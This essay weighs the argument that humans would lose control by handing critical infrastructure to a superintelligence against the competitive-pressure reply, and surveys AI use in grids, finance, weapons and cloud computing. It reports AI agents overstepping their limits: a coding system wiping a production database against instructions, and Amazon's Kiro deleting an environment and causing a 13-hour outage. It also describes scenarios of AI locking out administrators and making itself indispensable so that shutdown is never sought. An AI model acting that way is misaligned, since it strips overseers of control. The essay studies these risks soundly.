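# Giving a Superintelligent System Control over Critical Infrastructure: The Loss-of-Control Argument and the Competitive-Pressure Reply

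## The two arguments and the terms they use

People who run power grids, banks, armies and communication networks already leave many decisions to computers, and some are now trying AI systems for more of them. People in AI safety disagree about where that would lead if the AI became far more capable than the people relying on it. One side argues that humans would lose control and be unable to regain it. Those who reply often grant the danger, but expect that if a company or country holds back, a rival will go ahead and leave it worse off.

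An imaginary company runs a high-voltage grid. Its dispatchers can open and close power lines from the control room, and when they open one, the current it carried spreads over the others. The company has bought an AI system that works out which lines to switch. A dispatcher approves each order before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. An operator across the border, which competes with the company for data centres and factories, has dropped the approval step. Its system switches lines every few minutes, so the same wires carry more power and its customers pay less. The company's own system has a good record, and its dispatchers hardly ever refuse an order. The board has to decide whether to drop approval as well.

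The invented case reflects real pressures. Switching is cheap because it uses breakers that modern grids already have. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) add in *Power Grid Topology Control* that changing the layout of lines can alter power flow and stability across the whole network, whereas adjusting generation or demand acts more locally. According to *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, people still have to turn a computed plan into a safe sequence of switching orders, and that work grows with the grid while the number of licensed dispatchers cannot keep pace. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. European law creates an opposing pressure. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) treats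 human oversight as something grid operators must keep to comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Superintelligence and critical infrastructure

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper suggests that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans.

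Whether superintelligence is measured against individuals or organisations matters for control. A team of experts with time and good tools can often check the work of someone cleverer than any of them, so an organisation might still be able to control a system that outperformed each of its members. People would not have that check on a system that outperformed the organisation as a whole.

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a society, here chiefly weapons, finance, power grids and communications. Weapons can also endanger a society when they work as intended. One example of failure is the New York blackout of 2003, which lasted 29 hours, affected some 50 million people and led to as many as 90 deaths, according to *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published as its author's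 own view.

By December 2026 nobody had built a superintelligence in this sense, but AI had made substantial progress towards it. Genewein and colleagues list feats that AI systems had achieved at high cost, including porting a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more and better chips, was growing about tenfold a year. In late November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists that proof with several other AI results from the same week. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive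 as soon as 2027.

### The loss-of-control argument

The argument has three premises:

- L1: People would give a superintelligence effective control of critical infrastructure, willingly and in steps.
- L2: Nobody could be assured that it would do what people want.
- L3: People could not take control back.

Effective control is the practical ability to set goals for a system and reliably get them met, including by stopping or redirecting it. A person can lose it while keeping the recognised right to decide. In the grid case, the board gives up control without anyone seizing it. The board stops requiring approval for routine orders, then for urgent ones, and after a few quiet years it ends the night shift. This kind of voluntary handover is the central claim of the MIRI essay: "Humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". Its reasoning is that people connect the best available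 system to whatever it can improve. A system strong enough to threaten everyone would also be the best available, so it would probably already be running much of the economy.

L2 is weaker than the claim that the system would be hostile. It requires only that people cannot tell, from the evidence they have before the handover, whether the system would be hostile. Years of good switching orders show how a system behaves while dispatchers can overrule it, but they are poor evidence of how it would behave once nobody could overrule it.

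L3 could be true because the system might resist being turned off, or because people might have come to depend on it so heavily that they would not accept the consequences. The MIRI essay relies mainly on dependence, and on the difficulty of getting enough people to agree on a shutdown in time.

Together, L2 and L3 support the claim that if people hand control of critical infrastructure to a superintelligence, human control ends. The claim needs both premises. Without L2, the system might reliably do what people wanted, and people would still be directing it. Without L3, a handover that went wrong would be damaging, but people could correct it. The claim does not imply catastrophe, because a system that nobody could direct or stop might still treat people well, though they could not ensure that it continued to.

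L1, by contrast, is a forecast of what people will do, so the evidence for it has to come from economics, politics and the history of automation. Someone who is confident that no government would ever hand its missiles to a machine rejects L1 but can accept the conditional claim, and may be confident because governments accept that claim too. Conversely, proof that people will hand over everything would not show that they would lose control by doing so. The MIRI essay argues for L1 and L3 but explicitly leaves aside how AI systems come to have goals that their makers did not intend, so a reader persuaded by it still needs a separate case for L2.

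AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It argues that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will allocate most decisions to them. The systems can also manipulate the situation to take decisions that nobody gave them. Once AI makes most decisions, humans lose control of the future, which then goes badly by human values. The main counterargument it lists is that people already own software far superior to them, which makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will, and this does not generally seem to disempower them.

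That objection looks strong against the step from "AI makes most decisions" to "humans lose control". A navigation app can choose every turn while the driver chooses the destination and remains free to ignore the app. Superintelligence differs from the app in this respect only if something like L2 and L3 is true of it, and the number of decisions it makes does not establish that.

### The competitive-pressure argument

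This argument, too, has three premises, in which "we" may be a firm, an army or a country:

- C1: Whoever hands over control first gains a large advantage.
- C2: Rivals will hand over control whatever we do.
- C3: Being behind them is worse than the risk of doing it ourselves.

The conclusion is that we should hand over control. A toy example in the MIRI essay illustrates C1. Two investment firms use equally powerful AI systems to guide their trading. One has a team that tries to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its system blindly. If the systems reliably outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The example assumes the systems are reliable, so it leaves out the losses that checking is meant to prevent. But it does show where the advantage comes from, since the two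 systems are equally powerful and the second firm gains by not waiting for people.

People attach much higher stakes to C1 when the competitors are states. Some writers think that the first state with superintelligence could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues trace how this idea feeds talk of a race between the United States and China. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, arguing that it could end with the United States overtaken, with a war, or with humanity losing control of AI.

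Most of this talk is about building superintelligence before rivals do, and handing over control is a further step. A country could in principle build such a system without giving it control of the power grid or missiles. Competition creates pressure to hand over control only if the advantage depends on letting the system act, as it does for the two investment firms.

C2 depends heavily on the words "whatever we do". If a rival would hold back as long as we did, C2 is false and our restraint does some good; game theorists call that situation a trust dilemma. C3 is a comparison, and its plausibility varies with the infrastructure. A grid operator that falls behind loses customers, whereas a state that falls behind in weapons may fear for its existence. A person could reasonably accept the competitive argument for one and reject it for the other.

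### How both arguments can be right

The loss-of-control argument is about what happens to everyone after a handover, while the competitive-pressure argument is about what one party should do when it expects others to hand over control. Both can be sound, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose two countries each put the cost of losing human control at 100, and the cost of falling behind while human control survives at 40. Each believes that a handover by one country has a 30% chance of ending human control everywhere, and a handover by both a 40% chance. A country that expects its rival to go ahead then compares two expected costs:

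- Holding back costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 for the danger that the rival creates, plus 0.7 × 40 = 28 for being behind, which makes 58.
- Handing over costs 0.4 × 100 = 40.

Handing over control is the better choice. The rival reasons the same way, so both countries face an expected loss of 40, when they would have lost nothing by both holding back. If L2 and L3 are true, the countries have also misjudged the odds, and together they end human control for everyone, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs.

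The result depends on the countries' doubts. If both were certain that a handover by either one would end human control everywhere, a country whose rival had gone ahead would lose 100 whether it held back or handed over control too. Being behind would add nothing to the loss, C3 would fail, and neither country would have a competitive reason to proceed. So the two arguments are compatible only while the parties are unsure about L2 and L3, or care mostly about the years of profit or power before the loss. Evidence about L2 and L3 is therefore also relevant to the competitive argument, if both sides believe it.

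### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Worries about switching machines off date back almost to the first electronic computers. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel greatly humbled.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener doubted that people would recognise when to intervene. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. His main concern was that a machine could escape its makers' control by acting faster than they can follow, even if it is no cleverer than they are. They may understand what it was doing only after it has finished. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles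 work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. They have the power to intervene but lack the information to use it well. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. This links L3 to L2 without assuming superintelligence.

Wiener also applied the point to weapons. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to control the launch button in a push-button war. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars of that kind to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points with a strategy that the country would not survive.

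I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once machines could design better machines, "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines", with either utopia or human extermination as the result. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He nevertheless opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

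The competitive reply appears clearly in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that laws or customs forbidding it merely ensure "that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to erode safeguards, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than machines without them, and people would favour the more dangerous kind. These are early forms of C1 and C2. Vinge did not add C3 or advise anyone to go first. He thought the outcome inevitable but believed people could still influence the starting conditions, and he urged more work on using computers to amplify human intelligence.

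By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award ceremony, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction". Barrat later published the note in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good thought that people were lemmings and could not prevent the machines from taking over, "because of international competition". He therefore saw the rivalry that supports C2 as a reason to believe L1.

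## What it means to be in control of a system

Both arguments depend on what counts as human control, which people on opposite sides of the debate say they want to keep. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that humans must never cede control to superintelligence (O'Shei, 2026, *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied supporting a handover, though Williams (2026) doubts him in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. O'Shei thinks Altman's warning comes too late. Software developers may refuse to use AI coding tools, but they will lose their jobs to colleagues who accept them, so their freedom to choose is largely an illusion. O'Shei's complaint is that people can have the right to decide without being able to use it.

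### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, whether or not its holder can use it. The grid company's board has that right by law and contract and keeps it no matter how the switching system behaves, but effective control depends on what happens in the control room.

Some definitions of control describe only authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a military definition of control as the authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. A commander whose radios have failed is still in control under this definition.

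*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes two ways that authority can exist on paper but not in practice. A person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and an organisation may have the right to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the extreme case as "a veto preserved in form but never exercisable in force", and argues that even a well-meaning system could have reason to bring it about.

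Someone can have control without authority, as when a contractor holds the only administrator password for a switching system. A law that reserves decisions for people protects their formal authority, but their effective control depends on their information, skills and time.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues wanted a definition of control that would apply to a government or a schoolteacher as well as a power station. On their account, people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be inevitable, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Achieving a goal by luck does not count as control either. They leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context. They also list four requirements.

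People must be able to set a system's goals and change them. A grid company normally wants cheap power, but in an ice storm it wants the hospitals supplied whatever the price, and dispatchers need a way to give the switching system that priority. If the vendor fixed the system's objective at installation and nobody on site can change it, the company has no way to pursue its new goal. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who refuses to change route when the road to the airport is blocked, and so misses the whole holiday.

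Grid dispatchers also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They read the flows on the lines, choose what to switch, operate the breakers, and read the meters again to see what changed. The loop fails if a meter freezes, if the dispatchers misjudge what switching a line will do, or if they act correctly but too late. An AI system can weaken the sensing step even when the meters work, because dispatchers who see the grid mainly through its summaries depend on it for evidence that it has gone wrong.

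The third requirement is enough variety of response, an idea from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and one that measures the temperature once a year will fail however powerful it is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only the latter counts towards control. If dispatchers can operate every breaker by hand but are too afraid of causing a blackout to try, the company cannot rely on manual switching.

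Finally, the parts of an organisation must have compatible goals. For example, the switching system could meet its savings target every day by loading the lines so heavily that repair crews could never take one out of service, so the grid would decay.

The last two requirements often conflict. Giving part of an organisation more freedom lets it handle more kinds of trouble, but also gives it more ways to act against the organisation's aims. The approval step in the control room keeps the system's orders closer to what the company wants, but slows its responses. People can remove this step and still have control, just as a driver can while following a navigation app. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* suggests that limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can partly replace manual approval, if people can still constrain the system when conditions change.

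Control in this sense also has levels. The company might lose control of minute-by-minute switching but still control how many blackouts its customers suffer in a year. Losing control of only the lower levels is ordinary delegation, so the claim that human control would end has to cover the higher levels too.

### Aguirre's five conditions

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, sets a more specific standard. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five properties that "meaningful human control" of an AI system requires. In the grid case they would come to something like this:

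| Condition | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Dispatchers can tell why the system wants to open a line and what it is likely to do next |
| Goal modification | The company can replace "cheapest power" with "hospitals first" |
| Behavioural boundaries | The system cannot open certain breakers, whatever it calculates |
| Decision override | A dispatcher can cancel one order and leave the system running |
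| Emergency shutdown | Staff can switch the system off |

Chin and colleagues include most of these in their account too, with changing goals as a requirement and overriding and shutting down as ways of intervening. The main difference is over alignment, a match between what the system pursues and what people want. Chin and colleagues count alignment as one ingredient of control. Aguirre treats the two as separate and argues that people would lack meaningful control of even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, because it would think much faster and more deeply than they could follow. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre asks how anyone could control something they can neither understand nor predict.

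Suppose a switching system always does what the company wants and changes its goals on request, but has no off switch. Chin and colleagues could say that the company is in control because it sets goals and achieves them, but Aguirre could not, because the company can't turn the system off. Aguirre's stricter view is more useful for judging a handover, because people most need an off switch when they are wrong about whether the system will do what they want or change its goals on request. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise defines control as the ability to keep or regain control of a situation, especially when people have failed to understand or instruct the system in the normal way.

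Aguirre does not think the five conditions are strictly impossible to meet, and *Control Inversion* allows that developers might meet them with formally verified systems, whose behaviour they can prove mathematically, if they expanded the systems' abilities slowly and with extreme care. *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (Bryson, 2026), written for a NATO series, is more optimistic that people can maintain control.

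"Meaningful human control" has a longer history in the debate over autonomous weapons, where its meaning is also unsettled. Roff and Moyes (2016) treat it as a subject for negotiation, and leave open how far a person can be from an attack, in distance or time, and still control it. *Meaningful human control* summarises another account, which requires that each action be traceable to at least one human who properly understands the situation and its moral significance. That helps to settle who is responsible, but people can be fully responsible for something they can no longer stop, as an officer could be for a missile that nobody can recall.

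### Degrees of delegation

Between asking a system for advice and giving it permanent control, there are several arrangements:

| Degree | In the control room | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system recommends an order, and a dispatcher carries it out | Enough understanding to reject bad advice |
| Action after approval | The system acts once a dispatcher agrees | Time to review each order |
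| Action subject to veto | The system announces an order and acts in two minutes unless a dispatcher objects | Time to review, and attention at the right moment |
| Unsupervised but revocable action | The system acts alone, but the company can withdraw its permission | A way to notice trouble, and staff who can take over |
| Action that cannot be revoked | The system acts alone, and nobody can withdraw its permission | Justified confidence before the handover |

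If a distracted dispatcher does nothing, an order that needs approval waits, while an order subject only to a veto goes ahead. People often call the first arrangement having a human "in the loop" and the second having a human "on the loop." Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) criticizes policymakers for using "on" and "nearby" to move people further from the systems, and questions whether a person in any of these positions could oversee a complex one.

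The table leaves out supervision that happens after the system has acted. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which takes place before or during a system's operation, from oversight. A monthly inspection of the switching log might lead the company to change its rules, but it cannot stop an order that took effect three weeks earlier.

Withdrawing a system's permission to act does not undo what it has done. A government can disconnect a weapons system and still be unable to recall a missile it has already launched. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work well on AI agents, and that rollback may be impossible after consequential, irreversible actions. It therefore makes sense to decide how much to delegate for each kind of action rather than for the system as a whole.

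The official degree of control may also differ from the real one. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) predicts that a superintelligent tier of government would gradually displace the human tier below it by performing better on more and more problems, even if nobody changed the rules. The same thing can happen in a control room because of arithmetic.

### When approval becomes a formality

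Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dispatcher needs six minutes to review a switching order properly. The dispatcher checks the predicted flows, looks for crews working on the lines, and considers what would happen if another line failed. If two dispatchers can each spend 45 minutes an hour on reviews, together they can review 2 × 45 ÷ 6 = 15 orders an hour.

| Orders per hour | Time available for each | Share that can get a full review | Dispatchers required to review them all |
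|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 minutes | All | 2 |
| 30 | 3 minutes | Half | 4 |
| 180 | 30 seconds | One in twelve | 24 |

At 180 orders an hour, the company can still truthfully say that a person approves every one. Suppose one order in a thousand would do serious harm, and dispatchers catch eight in ten of those with a full review but one in ten with a 30-second glance. In 100 hours the system produces 18,000 orders, 18 of them harmful, and two dispatchers who glance at every order catch about two of the harmful ones.

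The dispatchers would do better by reviewing fewer orders. If they fully review the 15 riskiest orders each hour and let the rest through, and two-thirds of the harmful orders are among those 15, they catch about ten. The result then depends on how the company identifies risky orders. If the switching system picks them, the dispatchers are relying on the system they are supposed to check.

With a superintelligence, the least safe assumption is that an order can be checked in six minutes. Checking might take far longer as the reasoning behind the orders became harder to follow, and for some orders no amount of time might be enough. Hiring more dispatchers would not help. Chin and colleagues describe a person overseeing an assembly process too complex to judge, who becomes unable to decide and does nothing. They regard this as a predictable failure of the arrangement.

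### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade failures on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of falling dominoes, as opposed to standing the fallen ones back up. They distinguish three degrees:

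- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. In one real case, a coding system wiped a production database after explicit instructions not to change anything.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people get the systems offline.
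- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

One review of 130 works puts the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a threshold that the US government used for national-level events. It found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. Eight of those were bounded losses and four were strict losses.

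Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, so the axes are less independent than they look, and the graph cannot show an event that lasts forever but does little damage. This gap matters because the loss-of-control argument concludes that the loss would be permanent but leaves open how much harm would follow. For example, a superintelligence that treated people well but that nobody could remove has no obvious place among the three degrees.

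Official definitions differ on whether loss of control must be permanent. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, only the Code's definition covers the wiped database. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code was meant to go so far, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the European market. The Report's 2026 edition also seems to allow for recovery. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it describes regaining control as expensive or even impossible.

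The loss-of-control argument needs the stricter reading. If any temporary failure to direct a system counted as loss of control, it would be easy to show that a handover leads to it, but the conclusion would be much less alarming. Even "no clear path" does not specify how much disruption a path to regaining control may involve. A country might be able to regain its grid by accepting a three-week blackout that no government would choose. In Chin and colleagues' terms, it can take back control but will not. Premise L3, that people could not take control back, covers this case only if nobody really would accept the blackout.

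It may also be hard to say when control was lost. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise predicts that it will emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions.

### Hard cases

If a dispatcher has approved 10,000 orders in a row, the log would look the same whether she had checked each one or clicked through them all, so it cannot show whether she is in control. Her control depends on whether she would refuse a bad order. *Human Control* (2023), which defines control of shutdown mathematically, counts a person as vigilant if they request shutdown when it is needed, so someone who has never had cause to refuse can still qualify. The company could test her by secretly adding faulty orders to the queue. This test would be weaker if a superintelligence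 issued the orders, because staff can plant only the kinds of fault they know how to recognise.

*Human Control* also describes an agent that obeys every request to shut down but makes itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person has no reason to make one. A dispatcher working with such an agent checks the orders properly and could stop the system at any time. She has effective control over each order, but the company may no longer have effective control over whether to use the system.

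An operator may also be too slow to intervene. *Control Inversion* imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten 40-hour work weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy "quite persuasive": well-meaning staff would find ways to bypass their boss so that the company could keep working.

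A slow operator can still control a fast system. Protective relays disconnect faulty power lines in a fraction of a second, before any dispatcher could react, but engineers control them because they set a narrow rule in advance and know what the relay will do. A slow operator keeps control to the extent that they can predict or limit what the system does between interventions. The executive's company is too inventive to predict or limit in this way, and a superintelligence presumably would be too. People would then depend, as Wiener warned, on having given it the right purpose beforehand.

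People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people make with AI. In the grid case, suppose thousands of households let AI agents charge their cars when power is cheap. The price drops, the agents all start charging in the same minute, and demand jumps faster than the dispatchers can respond. By the definition Chin and colleagues use, the dispatchers have lost control, because they can no longer keep the grid stable. Yet each household can understand, redirect and switch off its own agent, so every agent could meet all five of Aguirre's conditions. Neither the Code nor the Report would clearly apply.

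The broader definition is more useful for identifying such dangers, but it would also count an ice storm that brought down the lines. The loss-of-control argument is narrower and doesn't cover the charging agents, because nobody gave them control of the grid and the households can end the disruption by unplugging their cars.

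## How much power grids, markets, weapons and networks already rely on AI

All four sectors used automation long before today's AI. Relays cut off faulty power lines, for example, and radar-guided guns shot at missiles. Each of these machines does one job within limits that its designers set in advance, whereas general-purpose AI can do many jobs, including some that its makers never planned for. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources for Australia's national science agency, calls such systems "frontier AI". They adapt to context, combine different kinds of information, use other software and can carry out tasks partly or wholly on their own.

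The loss-of-control argument is about a system with broad abilities and the authority to act. In 2026, few systems in critical infrastructure had both. The software with the most authority mostly had narrow abilities, while general-purpose AI mostly gave advice.

### Power grids

Electric utilities use AI mainly for forecasting and planning. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, describes deep learning that forecasts demand and weather and helps manage the trees near power lines. The New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data on vegetation, and National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up capacity on its network for large new customers. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities also use AI to choose which equipment to maintain first. People act on these results hours, months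 or years later, so they usually have time to reject a bad one.

Before a large data centre connects to the grid, engineers have to simulate how it would affect the grid. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project to build a model that could run a billion such scenarios in 24 hours. Planners now work with thousands, according to a talk by project leader Hendrik Hamann that the laboratory reported in *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*.

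Nobody could read a billion results, so software will have to choose which ones the planners see. An Arizona State University project aims to do this with AI that will assess thousands of combinations of weather, demand and new technology and identify the most critical, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). Planners would still decide what to build, but they would start from the software's list.

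Both projects belong to the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI. The programme funded 297 projects across all fields in its first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The department wants AI to improve grid planning, connections, operations and security, and to speed up some decisions by a factor of 20 to 100. Much of the work is at an early stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which leads a project on decisions in grid planning and operation, describes the first round of awards as a way to find promising approaches and test whether they help (PNNL, 2026).

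GridMind, a related project, is closer to control-room work. Dispatchers can question its AI agents in ordinary language. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes one agent that schedules generation and another that uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and find equipment that might fail. Language models coordinate the agents, but established engineering software calculates the numbers, because language models can invent plausible figures. In tests on standard model grids, GridMind consistently gave correct results, which is encouraging, though a live grid also has faulty meters and missing data. GridMind recommends actions but leaves operators to take them.

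California's grid operator already uses AI in its daily work. The software vendor OATI says that its system cut the time spent processing outages from six hours a day to 30 minutes by analysing outage notes and applying operating procedures. OATI also says that people keep full control of all critical decisions, though how much control they have depends on which decisions count as critical.

Nuclear plants may come next. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* proposes AI that would help operate reactors with a human in the loop, partly by interpreting plant data in real time. It also aims to cut operating costs by more than half, which could create pressure to cut the staff needed for human approval.

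Utilities have so far adopted AI cautiously. Roberts (2026), in *Why can't utilities innovate?*, remarks that every utility wants to be third to try a new grid technology. A panel covered in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* wanted AI to support workers rather than replace them, and to explain, before anyone sent out a crew, why it had flagged a defect. The imaginary company whose board is considering dropping approval for switching orders would be well ahead of these utilities in adopting AI.

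### Financial markets

Financial firms have delegated far more. On fast exchanges, software decides what to buy and sell without anyone approving individual orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) found in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that races on the London Stock Exchange to trade on the same information most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. People set limits on the software beforehand and can stop it afterwards. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that cancels all their unexecuted orders at once, though it does not reverse completed trades.

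Much of this software follows fixed rules or does one narrow kind of prediction. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, covers newer AI. Three-quarters of the firms that replied used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2% figure may now be too low.

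In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It also said a trading system could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. That would be a small case of misalignment, since the firm wanted profit but did not intend the system to help cause a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use in finance and lacked good data.

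AI agents can also spend money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer approve a particular basket of goods before the agent pays. The customer can instead sign instructions in advance, such as a price limit, and let the agent buy when it finds a match. The agent then acts unsupervised within a budget, much like a trading algorithm, except that a general-purpose model may be interpreting the instructions.

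### Weapons

Armed forces use weapons with nearly every degree of autonomy. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since about 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a human order, because the crew may have only seconds to react. It only defends the area near its own ship, and the crew can switch it off.

With newer targeting tools, people still decide whether to fire, but the tools influence their decisions. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images and other data and marks possible targets. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about 20 people in an army unit using Maven could roughly match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 in the Iraq War.

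*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an opinion essay from the US National Defense University, argues that AI systems influence commanders by filtering the information and options that reach them, so that commanders respond to an algorithm's priorities instead of unfiltered data. Annett and Giordano expect the effect to grow as the Pentagon puts commercial language models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. Figures on how often commanders reject a system's suggestions would be better evidence of how much control they have, but the essay gives none.

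Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant before authorising a strike. His sources said they mainly checked that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts cross-check against other intelligence. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers kept formal authority over each strike but had very little effective control over who was targeted.

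In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some drones therefore carry software that, for the last stretch of the flight, follows a target the pilot has already chosen. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still approves the attack but can't call it off after the link is lost.

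The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US rule on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself generally needs approval from senior officials both before development and before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises, including guns like Phalanx, from this requirement.

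### Communications and cloud computing

Communication networks have long been partly automated. Routers redirect traffic when a cable fails, and mobile base stations adjust their settings to suit nearby stations. These changes take seconds or minutes and follow rules that engineers can change. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network is fully automated. Several large operators have aimed for level 4, where a network predicts and fixes most problems without human help, even when they involve several kinds of equipment.

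Cloud companies have gone further with general-purpose agents, because much of their infrastructure is software, which AI is good at writing. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to businesses and governments. In one, in December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

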